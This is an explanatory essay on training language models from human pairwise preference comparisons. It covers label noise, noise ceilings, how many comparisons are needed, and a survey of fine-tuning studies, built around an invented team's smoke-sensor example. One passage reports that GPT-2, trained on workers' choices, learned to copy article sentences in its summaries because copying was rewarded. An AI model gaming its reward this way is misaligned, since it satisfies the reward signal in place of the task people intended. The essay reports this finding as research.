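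In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) tested this on moral judgements. They collected about 32,000 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and extracted a short description of the action from most of the anecdotes' titles. They then paired actions at random to make 10,000 dilemmas. For each pair, five Mechanical Turk workers said which action was less ethical. In one pair, all five said that telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The pairs used to develop and test models each received five more judgements.

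Lourie and colleagues trained two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on these pairs. They measured the loss on people's votes, where a model that always answers 50 per cent gets 0.693. Training on vote shares instead of majority labels reduced RoBERTa's loss from 0.578 to 0.570 and BERT's from 0.604 to 0.594. The F1 score, which is close to accuracy here because the two answers were about equally common, hardly changed (0.757 to 0.764 for RoBERTa, 0.728 to 0.725 for BERT). Training on shares seems to make a model better at predicting how divided people are, but not much better at predicting which answer most of them chose.

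In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the Scruples data. Their losses on the paired dilemmas fell by between 1 and 8 per cent, to 0.700, 0.699 and 0.684, but two of the three still did slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time. The comparison with BERT and RoBERTa isn't quite fair, because Lourie and colleagues had adjusted their models' overall confidence before testing, which lowers this loss. Even so, the larger models may have learned little except to give less confident answers.

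### One score for people who want different things

Shares preserve the disagreement on each comparison, but the model still has to fit them all with one score per outcome. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the effect of this constraint when answers depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a worker's answer but isn't in the model's input. Hidden context includes a worker's values and any private guess about where the smoke comes from.

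They prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to such answers ranks outcomes by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often. The result holds because, at the best fit, each outcome's predicted vote shares against its rivals add up to the same total as its real shares, so the model must give a higher score to an outcome with a larger total.

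This example uses the group sizes and rankings from one of their proofs. There is a faint smell of smoke at 3 a.m., and the possible outcomes are a loud alarm, a quiet chime in the parents' bedroom, and silence. Sixty per cent of workers rank them alarm, chime, silence; thirty per cent rank them chime, silence, alarm; and ten per cent rank them silence, chime, alarm. The best-fitting scores are 1.17 for the chime, 1.03 for the alarm and 0 for silence.

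| Comparison | Workers who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm or chime | 60% | 46% |
| Alarm or silence | 60% | 74% |
| Chime or silence | 90% | 76% |

The model ranks the chime first although 60 per cent of workers prefer the alarm to it. Collecting more data would not help. Combining workers' judgements into majority labels before training might, but three judgements per label are too few. If many contexts have this pattern and each label is a majority of three, the chime's vote shares still add up to more than the alarm's (1.32 against 1.30). With majorities of five, the alarm has the higher total (1.37 against 1.31).

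Forty per cent of workers put the alarm last, so one could defend the chime as a compromise. Whether it is the wrong answer depends on how much the outcomes matter to each group, and Whitfill and Slocum's theorem showed that comparisons alone can't always reveal this. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order matches the order of average utility if the hidden differences act like random noise of the same kind on every outcome. Ordinary carelessness comes fairly close to meeting that condition, but a group that consistently puts privacy first does not.

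Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the model output a spread of scores for each outcome instead of a single number. They tested this on a chatbot dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined, so the method detected that the combined data mixed two criteria. But 320 comparisons are probably too few to estimate such spreads.

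### The highest score a perfect model could get

The labels in the held-out set have errors too. If each judgement matches the population's majority view with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a majority of three matches it with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

For a majority of five the figure is 0.942. A model that always predicted the majority view would agree with about 90 per cent of the team's labels, so the noise ceiling is about 72 of the 80 held-out comparisons. The fine-tuned model's 64 looks better against this ceiling (89 per cent) than against all 80 comparisons (80 per cent).

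The team can also correct its scores for the noise. Let t be the model's true accuracy, the share of comparisons on which it matches the majority view. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

observed accuracy = 0.896t + 0.104(1 − t), which gives t = (observed accuracy − 0.104) / 0.792.

Correcting for disagreement between workers raises the base model's score from 70 per cent to about 75 per cent, and the fine-tuned model's from 80 per cent to about 88 per cent. The gain from fine-tuning grows from 10 points to nearly 13. The correction increases any sampling error from the choice of the 80 items by the same factor, so the corrected figures are no more certain than the raw ones.

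The correction assumes that workers err independently, that the model's errors are unrelated to errors in the labels, and that 0.8 applies to every comparison. If workers and the model misread a question in the same way, their shared mistake counts as a correct answer for the model. The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose that half the comparisons are obvious, and each worker is right with probability 0.98, while the other half are close, and the probability is 0.62. The average is still 0.8, but the majority of three is right 99.9 per cent of the time on the obvious comparisons and only 68 per cent on the close ones, so the ceiling falls to 84 per cent. Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Don’t Label Twice* that, in general, using the average probability can only overestimate the quality of majority labels.

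A team that estimates the probability from its own data can make a larger error. With this mixture, workers would be unanimous on about 62 per cent of comparisons. If the team assumed that all comparisons were equally hard, it would infer a probability of 0.85 and a ceiling of 94 per cent, which is ten points too high. When a question splits the population exactly in half, there is no majority view to match, so the label is random and no correction can help.

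Lourie and colleagues built an estimator for this situation, called BEST. It assumes each comparison has its own probability that a random worker picks the first option, and finds the distribution of these probabilities that best explains the recorded votes. It then calculates the expected score of an oracle that knows every probability and always picks the more likely answer. In simulations with three judgements per item, the estimate of the oracle's accuracy was off by 1.1 per cent, though the error could well be larger with a set of 400 comparisons. The Allen Institute for AI's *What's the BEST performance on your data?* is a free online calculator for this estimator.

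On the test pairs in Scruples, the estimated ceiling was an F1 score of 0.846. People scored 0.804 and the best model 0.783. In 2020 the model was therefore about 6 points below the estimated ceiling, though it was 22 points below a perfect score. The researchers had vetted the workers by how well they agreed with one another, so the ceiling for a less selected crowd would probably be lower.

### More judges or more comparisons

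The 320 training comparisons use 960 judgements. The team could instead have written 960 comparisons and bought one judgement on each. That would have given three times as many labels, but they would have been 80 per cent accurate instead of about 90.

Dorner and Hardt prove that when a test set is used to find out which of two models is more accurate, the best use of a large labelling budget is to collect one label per item. A numerical search over nearly five billion configurations suggests that this holds for small budgets too. The expected gap between two models' test scores is the true gap multiplied by 2m − 1, where m is the accuracy of the labels. If single judgements are 80 per cent accurate, this factor is 0.6, and taking the majority of three judgements raises it by 32 per cent, to 0.792. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items instead divides the random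 error by √3, which increases the gap relative to the error by 73 per cent.

The evidence on training is more mixed. Khetan and colleagues found, in theory and in image-recognition experiments, that one label per example is best if workers are good enough and new examples cost almost nothing. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled noise to the labels of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples instead of adding new ones helped more as the noise increased. According to Dorner and Hardt's summary of earlier studies, Sheng and colleagues (2008) found that repeated labels helped some decision-tree learners when the labels were very noisy. Chen and colleagues (2021) found the opposite for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise, which is the closest case to this one.

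*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* suggests that the size of the budget also matters. This 2024 paper reports results for models trained on a mixture of cheap, unreliable labels and expensive, reliable ones. On a $65 budget, one training method reached 75 per cent accuracy when the cheap labels cost 1 cent each and 54 per cent when they cost 50 cents. On a $4,097 budget, it reached 86 per cent at both prices.

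All of this favours 960 single judgements, provided that new comparisons are nearly free. Dorner and Hardt list expensive unlabelled data as an exception to their theorem, and the exception probably applies to the invented team. A judgement costs 12.5 cents. If writing a context with its four comparisons takes $10 of staff time, the 80 training contexts and 960 judgements cost $920. For the same money, the team could get only about 350 comparisons with one judgement each, which is clearly worse than 320 comparisons with three judgements each. If a language model can write good contexts for almost nothing, single judgements are again the better choice. In either case, the team should consider using the two unused pairs in each context, since they need no new writing.

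Asking a third worker only when the first two disagree can save money without losing any labels, because the third can't change the majority if the first two agree. If each worker picks a given answer with probability 0.8, two workers disagree 32 per cent of the time. Each comparison then takes 2.32 judgements on average, or about 742 in total instead of 960. The record of how divided the workers were is less complete, though. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) uses a more elaborate version that stops buying labels for an image once it is confident of the answer. In simulations, this left enough money to label about 50 per cent more images in one comparison and 23 per cent more in another.

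Other researchers recommend far more judges per item because they measure how people's responses vary, not just which label the majority chooses. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which uses simulations that preserve this variation, concludes that as many as 100 responses per item can be the best use of a fixed budget. In similar simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), finding a statistically significant difference between two models took 5,000 responses in total with plain accuracy. With two other measures it took only 1,000, with 40 to 100 responses on each item. A team that wants its model to predict how people divide over the sensor therefore needs many more judges on fewer questions.

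The invented team can afford two extra judgements on each of the 80 held-out comparisons. These would cost $20 and, if the probability is 0.8 throughout, raise the ceiling from 90 to 94 per cent.

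## How many comparisons the statistics requires

The invented team has 320 comparisons to train on. Whether that is enough depends on what the team wants to learn. Asking roughly 20 people could settle a single question on which a large majority agrees. Learning a separate score for every outcome in every context would take hundreds of comparisons and still give the model no basis for scoring outcomes in a new context. If the scores depend on a few features that many contexts share, 320 comparisons might be enough.

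### Settling one comparison

Suppose the team wants to establish whether most people prefer the sensor that phones the old man's daughter. It asks n people and tests the result against an even split. By convention, the team accepts a 5 per cent risk of announcing a majority when the population is evenly split, and wants an 80 per cent chance (the power of the test) of detecting a majority that exists. If the true share is p, it needs about

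n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

people, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5 per cent and 80 per cent. This comes to 194 people if the true split is 60 to 40, and 20 if it is 80 to 20. A split of 55 to 45 takes 783.

Three judgements can never pass this test, because three people would all agree a quarter of the time even if the population were evenly split. Passing takes at least six people, all giving the same answer. The team's 1,200 judgements would be enough to settle about six questions with a 60 to 40 split, or 60 questions with an 80 to 20 split.

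A team training a model doesn't need to be as sure of each label as an opinion pollster would, because errors in the labels partly cancel out when one set of scores has to fit many of them. How well the errors cancel depends on how many separate numbers the team is trying to learn.

### A separate score for every outcome

The most cautious approach gives each outcome in each context its own score and assumes that scores in one context carry no information about scores in another. The comparisons within a context must then link all its outcomes, directly or through a chain. If no comparison links the alarm or the chime to the other outcomes, we could add 10 to both scores without changing the predictions for the comparisons we collected.

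Linking m outcomes takes at least m − 1 comparisons, so linking 10 outcomes in each of 100 contexts takes at least 9 × 100 = 900. The invented project has only four outcomes per context, so it needs at least 300. Its 400 comparisons form a ring in each context. Scores fitted separately for each context give no information about a new one. The 80 held-out comparisons all come from new contexts, so using these scores would amount to guessing and get about 40 right, fewer than the base model's 56.

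Linked scores can still be inaccurate. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that with d outcomes and n judgements, the total squared error of the scores shrinks at best in proportion to d²/n. The average per outcome is then proportional to d/n, so accuracy depends on the number of judgements per outcome. With three judgements on each pair in a ring of four, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of at least 1 for the score difference between two neighbours. That is large compared with 1.39, the difference that corresponds to an 80 to 20 split. The team would need 16 times as many judgements to reduce the standard error to a quarter of its size.

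The choice of pairs also matters. The table gives the total squared error for four patterns of pairs, relative to asking about every pair equally often, when each pattern uses the same number of judgements and the true scores are nearly equal.

| Pairs asked about | 4 outcomes | 10 outcomes | 30 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One outcome against each of the others | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
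| A ring | 1.1 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| A chain | 1.7 | 3.7 | 10.3 |

Errors add up along a chain of comparisons, so long chains give poor estimates. The team lost very little accuracy by using rings of four. Shah and colleagues also tested several patterns of comparison on Mechanical Turk, where 140 workers per experiment compared things such as the areas of circles and the distances between cities. Generally, asking about every pair worked best and using a chain worked worst.

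A chain or a hub works only under the Bradley-Terry model or a similar assumption. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that under weaker assumptions, linking the outcomes may not be enough even with unlimited data. For example, suppose workers' answers depend only on which outcome is better, not on how much better it is. If the team compares every outcome only with silence, it will learn which outcomes beat silence, but never which of those is best.

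### Scores built from shared features

A score can instead depend on features that many contexts share, such as how much danger an outcome removes, how much sleep it costs and how much privacy it takes away. An answer about a smoke alarm then also affects the score of a carbon monoxide detector in a hotel. If φ₁(A, C) to φ_d(A, C) are the values of d features for outcome A in context C, the score is

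u(A, C) = θ₁φ₁(A, C) + … + θ_dφ_d(A, C),

and the team has to learn only the d weights θ, however many outcomes and contexts there are.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this case with features from a pretrained model whose final layer they replace. They show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

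K √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where K is a constant that they don't specify. The squared error therefore falls roughly as d/n. "Error" here means the typical mistake in the score difference for pairs like those in the training data. If no training pair differs in privacy, the bound doesn't limit the error in the privacy weight at all.

This gap matters most when a model has to choose among outcomes. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which always picking the outcome with the highest fitted score loses a fixed amount of value on average, however large n is, because an outcome that hardly appears in the data can get a high score by luck. Lowering the scores of such outcomes solves the problem in their analysis.

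If the formula for the score is right and n is much larger than d, classical statistics also gives the constant. The average squared error in the score differences is about d / (n p(1 − p)), where p is the typical share of workers who choose the more popular outcome. When workers split 80 to 20, the team needs about 25 judgements per feature for a typical error of 0.5, so its 960 training judgements would be enough for about 38 features.

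Language models have far more than 38 features. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized Meta model, represents each piece of text with 4,096 numbers. Learning a weight for each of them from 320 comparisons could easily overfit, and fine-tuning the whole model adjusts billions of numbers. Estimates based on d are therefore encouraging only if a small number of changes to the model produce nearly all of the improvement.

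### How few numbers fine-tuning needs

An older result suggests that this is often true. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many adjustable numbers a model needs to reach 90 per cent of full fine-tuning's benchmark score. They picked d random directions in the space of all the model's parameters and trained only how far to move along each one. They repeated this with different values of d and called the smallest value that reached 90 per cent the intrinsic dimension.

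RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, needed only 207 adjustable numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, and 774 to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same tasks. The intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining went on and tended to be lower in larger models. A plausible explanation is that pretraining produces most of the useful features, so fine-tuning only has to adjust how the model uses them.

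The experiment shows that few numbers need adjusting, but it doesn't show that a few hundred comparisons are enough to find their values. The paraphrase task had about 3,700 training examples and the question task about 363,000. The 90 per cent standard is also lenient. In the invented project, 90 per cent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy is 72 per cent, and the base model gets 70 per cent without fine-tuning.

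Newer evidence is less direct. In a 2026 experiment described below, researchers trained only a final linear layer on top of a much larger frozen model and got useful accuracy from 10,000 pairs. This suggests that the features in current models contain a lot of information about preferences, but it doesn't measure how many of those features the task requires.

### When no scores fit the answers

So far, the calculations have assumed that true scores exist. Pukdee and colleagues instead start from the data and ask what training can recover. Let P(C, A, B) be the probability that a comparison drawn from the data has context C, winner A and loser B. They define the conditional preference distribution as

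ω(A over B given C) = P(C, A, B) / (P(C, A, B) + P(C, B, A)).

This is the share of comparisons between A and B in context C that A wins. It is defined for every pair that appears in the data, whether or not anyone's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

A score function can reproduce these shares exactly if and only if each outcome A has a positive number h(A, C) such that the odds of A beating B are h(A, C) / h(B, C). The score is then ln h(A, C). Odds must therefore multiply along a chain of comparisons. In the earlier example with the faint smell of smoke, 60 per cent of workers preferred the alarm to the chime (odds of 1.5) and 90 per cent preferred the chime to silence (odds of 9). The odds of the alarm beating silence would have to be 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, which is 93 per cent. Only 60 per cent of workers preferred the alarm to silence, so no score function fits exactly.

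Pukdee and colleagues also show that scores always exist if the winner and the loser are statistically independent within each context. An outcome's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of appearing as a winner to its probability of appearing as a loser. Pairs made by editing one outcome to produce the other, like the scenarios about the apple and the detergent pod, break this condition. Scores can sometimes fit such data too, but this result doesn't guarantee it.

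When no scores fit, training finds the closest approximation. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real and predicted shares, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. This divergence is a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

The team's choice of pairs can therefore change the ranking, even with unlimited data. In the smoke example, the fitted model ranked the chime above the alarm when all three pairs were equally common. If the workers' opinions stay the same but the team asks them to compare the alarm with the chime twice as often as either other pair, the alarm comes out ahead, with a predicted share of 52 per cent.

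Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 16 items, which served as both contexts and outcomes. They used a small neural network to generate true scores between −1 and 1. In one version, the shares matched these scores exactly. In the other, they added circular preferences that no scores could reproduce but which left the best-fitting scores unchanged.

| Training comparisons | Score error, shares fit | Share error, shares fit | Score error, circular | Share error, circular |
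|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 6.9 points | 0.25 | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.19 | 5.4 points | 0.21 | 9.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 2.8 points | 0.07 | 6.6 points |

As predicted, the learned scores approached the same target in both versions, while the error in the predicted shares stayed larger with circular preferences. But the score error fell slowly. With 1,024 times as much data, it fell by a factor of about 2.5 in the first version and 3.5 in the second, whereas it would have fallen by a factor of 32 if the squared error fell as d/n. The smallest runs also benefited from another 2,048 comparisons, which the researchers used to choose the training settings.

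### Margin and connectivity

The main theorem gives a lower limit on accuracy. It starts from the fact that a model orders two outcomes correctly whenever its error in their score difference is smaller than the true difference, or margin. If true scores exist and the model is able to represent them, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × λ).

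This holds for any positive k, so we can choose the k that gives the highest limit. The complexity term is a measure of how easily the model's possible scoring functions could fit random labels, plus an allowance for an unlucky sample that shrinks as 1/√n. D is an unspecified constant, and λ is the connectivity, explained below. Complexity divided by λ limits the average squared error in the score differences. Dividing by k² then limits how often the error can exceed k, because large errors must be rare if the average squared error is small.

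Suppose the average squared error is 0.1 and 75 per cent of test pairs have a margin of at least 1, which corresponds to a split of about 73 to 27. With k = 1, the guaranteed accuracy is 75 − 10 = 65 per cent. If 90 per cent of pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, the guaranteed accuracy with k = 0.5 is only 90 − 40 = 50 per cent. The true accuracy could be much higher than either figure.

Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. Take any two scoring functions the model could learn. Calculate how much they disagree about score differences on the training pairs, and divide by how much they disagree about the outcomes in the test. The connectivity λ is the smallest value this ratio can take:

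λ = min over f, g of (mean squared disagreement on training pairs) / (variance of f − g over test outcomes).

If two functions agree on every training pair but disagree in the test, λ is zero, and more comparisons of the same kind won't help. With separate scores, this happens when the comparisons leave some outcomes unlinked. With shared features, it happens when the training pairs never differ in a feature that matters in the test, such as privacy. A more flexible model has the same connectivity or less, because it includes more pairs of functions that could disagree.

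Pukdee and colleagues varied both quantities in their artificial data. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy most when the training set was small. They varied connectivity by changing how they chose the losing outcomes. Connectivity was 3.3 when they chose losers at random, but only 0.03 when they chose very bad outcomes and 0.006 when they chose outcomes from the top of the range. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing losers to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide.

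They then took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets of real chatbot data, used each sample to train a linear layer on top of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested all four layers on the same UltraFeedback test set.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
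| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With the same number of labels, the choice of training data made an 8-point difference. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF match the test poorly because they emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers general requests. SHP, which had better connectivity, outperformed both safety datasets despite its narrower margins.

Four datasets are too few to show that connectivity explains the differences. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but gave slightly higher accuracy. The test labels came from another reward model rather than from people. Connectivity should also be 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but it was only 0.0009 for UltraFeedback tested on UltraFeedback. This may be partly because the measure depends on the worst of thousands of directions, which is hard to estimate from a sample.

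### Choosing which pairs to ask

The most useful lesson for the invented team is to vary the contexts and the ways in which outcomes differ. The team should also avoid asking only obvious questions, because lopsided answers give little information about the size of a score difference. The information from one judgement is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing a given outcome, so a question with a 98 to 2 split gives about 8 per cent as much as an evenly split one. But the label on an evenly split question is almost random, and getting it right matters little. Moderately lopsided questions are a sensible compromise, since an 80 to 20 split still gives 64 per cent as much information as an even one.

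One way to widen the margins is to generate several candidates and ask which is best. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study datasets in which the winner is the best of N candidates and the loser is another candidate from the same group. A larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because middling outcomes are rarely compared with each other. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are cheap. In an experiment on UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

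A reward model picked the winners in this experiment, and the apparent fourfold saving in labels leaves out the work human workers would do to find the best of 16. Pukdee and colleagues suggest a knockout tournament, which they say takes log₂ N comparisons for N candidates, but that is the number of rounds. A tournament of 16 has four rounds and takes 15 comparisons, so finding 2,048 winners takes 30,720 comparisons, far more than 8,192. Using winners saves work only if a worker can pick the best candidate at a glance, which is easier with pictures than with descriptions of outcomes. It also makes the size of the score differences depend on N, so they no longer reflect how divided the workers are.

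The margin between two outcomes also grows faster with N if more of the candidates fall between them in quality. In a test on PKU-SafeRLHF, including more low-scoring replies among the candidates improved accuracy, probably because more candidates then fell between the harmful and the acceptable replies. A team that cares about the difference between an alarm and silence could include some middling outcomes, such as a quiet chime.

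Active selection means choosing new questions based on earlier answers. If workers never made mistakes, 22 comparisons chosen one at a time would be enough to rank 10 outcomes, whereas a list fixed in advance would need all 45 pairs to guarantee the full order. With a language model, the usual approach is to train on a first batch, find the comparisons where the model's predictions are least certain, and give those to workers next.

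Active selection is risky when the aim is to correct the model's values. If the base model confidently favours silence over the alarm in a fire, a method that selects questions by uncertainty will never include that comparison. The team should therefore choose a substantial share of its training questions without using the model's outputs. It should also choose the held-out questions before active selection begins, because a test made up of questions that were difficult for the model would understate its accuracy on ordinary ones.

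### Why the theory can't name a number

The accuracy theorem contains an unspecified constant, but its proof gives enough detail to estimate it. Suppose that all scores lie between −3 and 3, that training and test pairs come from the same distribution, and that the model can't fit random labels at all. The proof then guarantees an average squared error below 1, with 95 per cent confidence, only after about 50 billion comparisons. The experiments produced useful results with a few thousand. The guarantee requires far more because it has to cover the worst possible data and because each step of the proof loosens the bound. The theorem still helps show which properties of a dataset matter.

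The classical estimate is 25 judgements per feature, but the team can't tell in advance how many features, d, its own case involves. Ten features would take 250 judgements, 207 would take about 5,200, and all 4,096 of Llama's would take about 100,000.

It can, however, measure a learning curve. For example, it could set aside 16 of its 80 training contexts, train separate copies of the model on 16, 32 and 64 of the others, and test each copy on the 16 it set aside. If accuracy is still clearly rising at 64 contexts, more comparisons will probably help.

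## What a few dozen to a few thousand labels change in a pretrained model

The invented team can measure its learning curve only after buying the comparisons, but earlier experiments give some idea of what to expect. They used between 4 and 60,000 labels. The number of labels alone is a poor guide, because the experiments also differ in what the labels were, who or what supplied them, and how much the model could already do.

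### Thousands of comparisons

A few thousand human choices were enough to change the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue short excerpts from books. Workers read four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive one. The researchers trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices, then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 more likely to write text that the reward model scored highly.

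They tested the result on 1,024 excerpts, with three workers judging each. The majority preferred the adjusted model's text to the original's 88 per cent of the time in the happy task and 86 per cent in the descriptive one. Models trained on 20,000 choices were barely better than those trained on 5,000, beating them 52 and 53 per cent of the time, and performance dropped only with fewer than 5,000. Picking the best of four implies three pairwise comparisons, so 5,000 choices contain about 15,000 comparisons, 47 times as many as the invented team has for training. The labels were also noisy. In the happy task, the researchers and the hired workers picked the same continuation only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

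The number of labels needed depends on the standard, and beating an unadjusted GPT-2 is a fairly low standard. Ziegler and colleagues also ran a simulation with a smaller model, using a program with a known scoring rule to make the choices. The model needed 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the scoring rule.

More labels don't help if workers reward the wrong thing. The researchers used 60,000 choices to train GPT-2 to summarise news articles, and it copied whole sentences from the article 98 per cent of the time. Workers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 84 per cent of the articles. The instructions had told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate.

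In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models of several sizes on different numbers of comparisons, with a larger reward model supplying the labels in place of people. Their results were more discouraging, with a loss barely better than chance below about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, every model improved with more data, but larger models didn't reach it with much less data. Going through the same data four times made no difference to the quality of the final replies, while going once through four times as much data made them much better, so the small sets lacked distinct comparisons rather than training steps.

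The threshold probably doesn't carry over to the invented project, though at face value it means that 320 comparisons are nearly useless. Those reward models began at about chance, whereas the team's base model gets 70 per cent right before any training. Many of the reward models were also tiny by current standards, and the main experiments on the amount of data used one with 12 million parameters.

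A more recent formula describes how slowly the returns diminish. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is how far the later optimisation may move the chatbot from its starting point, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence. The labels in these experiments came from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the models that learned from them had 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. If K is large, going from 320 comparisons to 640 improves performance by about 6 per cent, and going to 3,200 improves it by about 18 per cent. This is only a rough guide for the invented team, because the formula concerns the quality of a chatbot's replies, not accuracy on held-out comparisons,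 and it may not hold for a few hundred labels.

If K is smaller than ln M, extra comparisons don't help. This might explain why GPT-2 gained nothing from choices beyond the first 5,000 in the descriptive task. Ziegler and colleagues set K to 6 there, and ln 5,000 is about 8.5. The match could be a coincidence, since the formula leaves out constants.

The method in *ResponseRank* trains on how strongly annotators agreed as well as on which option won. On one benchmark, it matched the final result of ordinary Bradley-Terry training with about 30 per cent fewer comparisons.

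### Ten thousand comparisons of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much closer to the invented project, because it compared outcomes rather than chatbot replies. The outcomes included receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They trained the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,196 comparisons to make its preferences match those of a citizen assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to represent the public. On another 2,550 comparisons, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

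The labels came from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rather than from citizens. For each question, the researchers gave it six profiles based on US census data and asked it to answer as each person would. Each profile included an age, an occupation, an income and a randomly assigned political party. The 90.6 per cent therefore measures agreement with one model's simulation of Americans. These labels may also be easier to learn than real people's answers, because the two models come from the same family and were probably trained on much of the same text.

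The test was also easier than the invented team's. The comparisons involved only 373 outcomes, and the researchers divided the questions, not the outcomes, between training and testing. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The model could therefore do well by learning one score for each outcome, without learning anything about outcomes it hadn't seen. The questions also had no contexts, whereas the invented team tests its model on new contexts.

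Training cut the Llama model's error rate from 26.8 to 9.4 per cent, a reduction of about two thirds. In the invented project, it cuts errors by one third, with about 3 per cent as many comparisons and a harder test. That would be a good result, but a team that got it with so little data and a harder test should be a little suspicious of it.

### Written answers and ratings

A comparison shows the model which of two options won, while a written example shows it a whole answer. This is one reason experiments with written examples can use so few of them, and why their sample sizes don't carry over to comparisons.

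In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 on only 80 questions and answers (*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*). They first decided what position the model should take on eight sensitive subjects, for example that beauty is subjective. A professional writer then wrote answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten targeted subjects on which GPT-3 had done badly.

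The test consisted of 40 new questions, all on the sensitive subjects. Evaluators who didn't know which model had produced an answer rated how well it matched the intended position, from 1 to 5. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Ratings improved significantly in all eight categories, and the effect was larger in larger models. The average changes were modest, with ratings rising from 3.26 to 3.47 for terrorism and from 2.98 to 3.40 for sexual activity. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the original model answered yes, and the fine-tuned one answered that there were no moral or ethical grounds for them.

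Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia unrelated to the chosen positions. This made its answers less toxic too, but by a smaller amount, so part of the improvement came from training on good prose. They estimated that about 60 examples were the minimum because, in small trials, punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question mostly stopped improving at around that number. Those measures concern the form of the answers, so the estimate doesn't show how many examples it takes to change values.

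In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained models on ratings. They generated 594 statements expressing 20 values, such as achievement or concern for nature, and asked three models to rate from 1 to 6 how much each statement motivated them. They then trained each model to give a low rating to every statement about one chosen value and to keep its own earlier ratings for the other 19. Pairing the statements with differently worded questions produced about 16,000 samples, but each value had only about 30 different statements, including those held out for testing.

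| Model | Fall in the chosen value's rating | Change in other values' ratings | Gain in moral judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.03 | 0.21 | 2.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.24 | 0.12 | 11.4% |
| Falcon3 7B | 1.87 | 0.16 | 0.9% |

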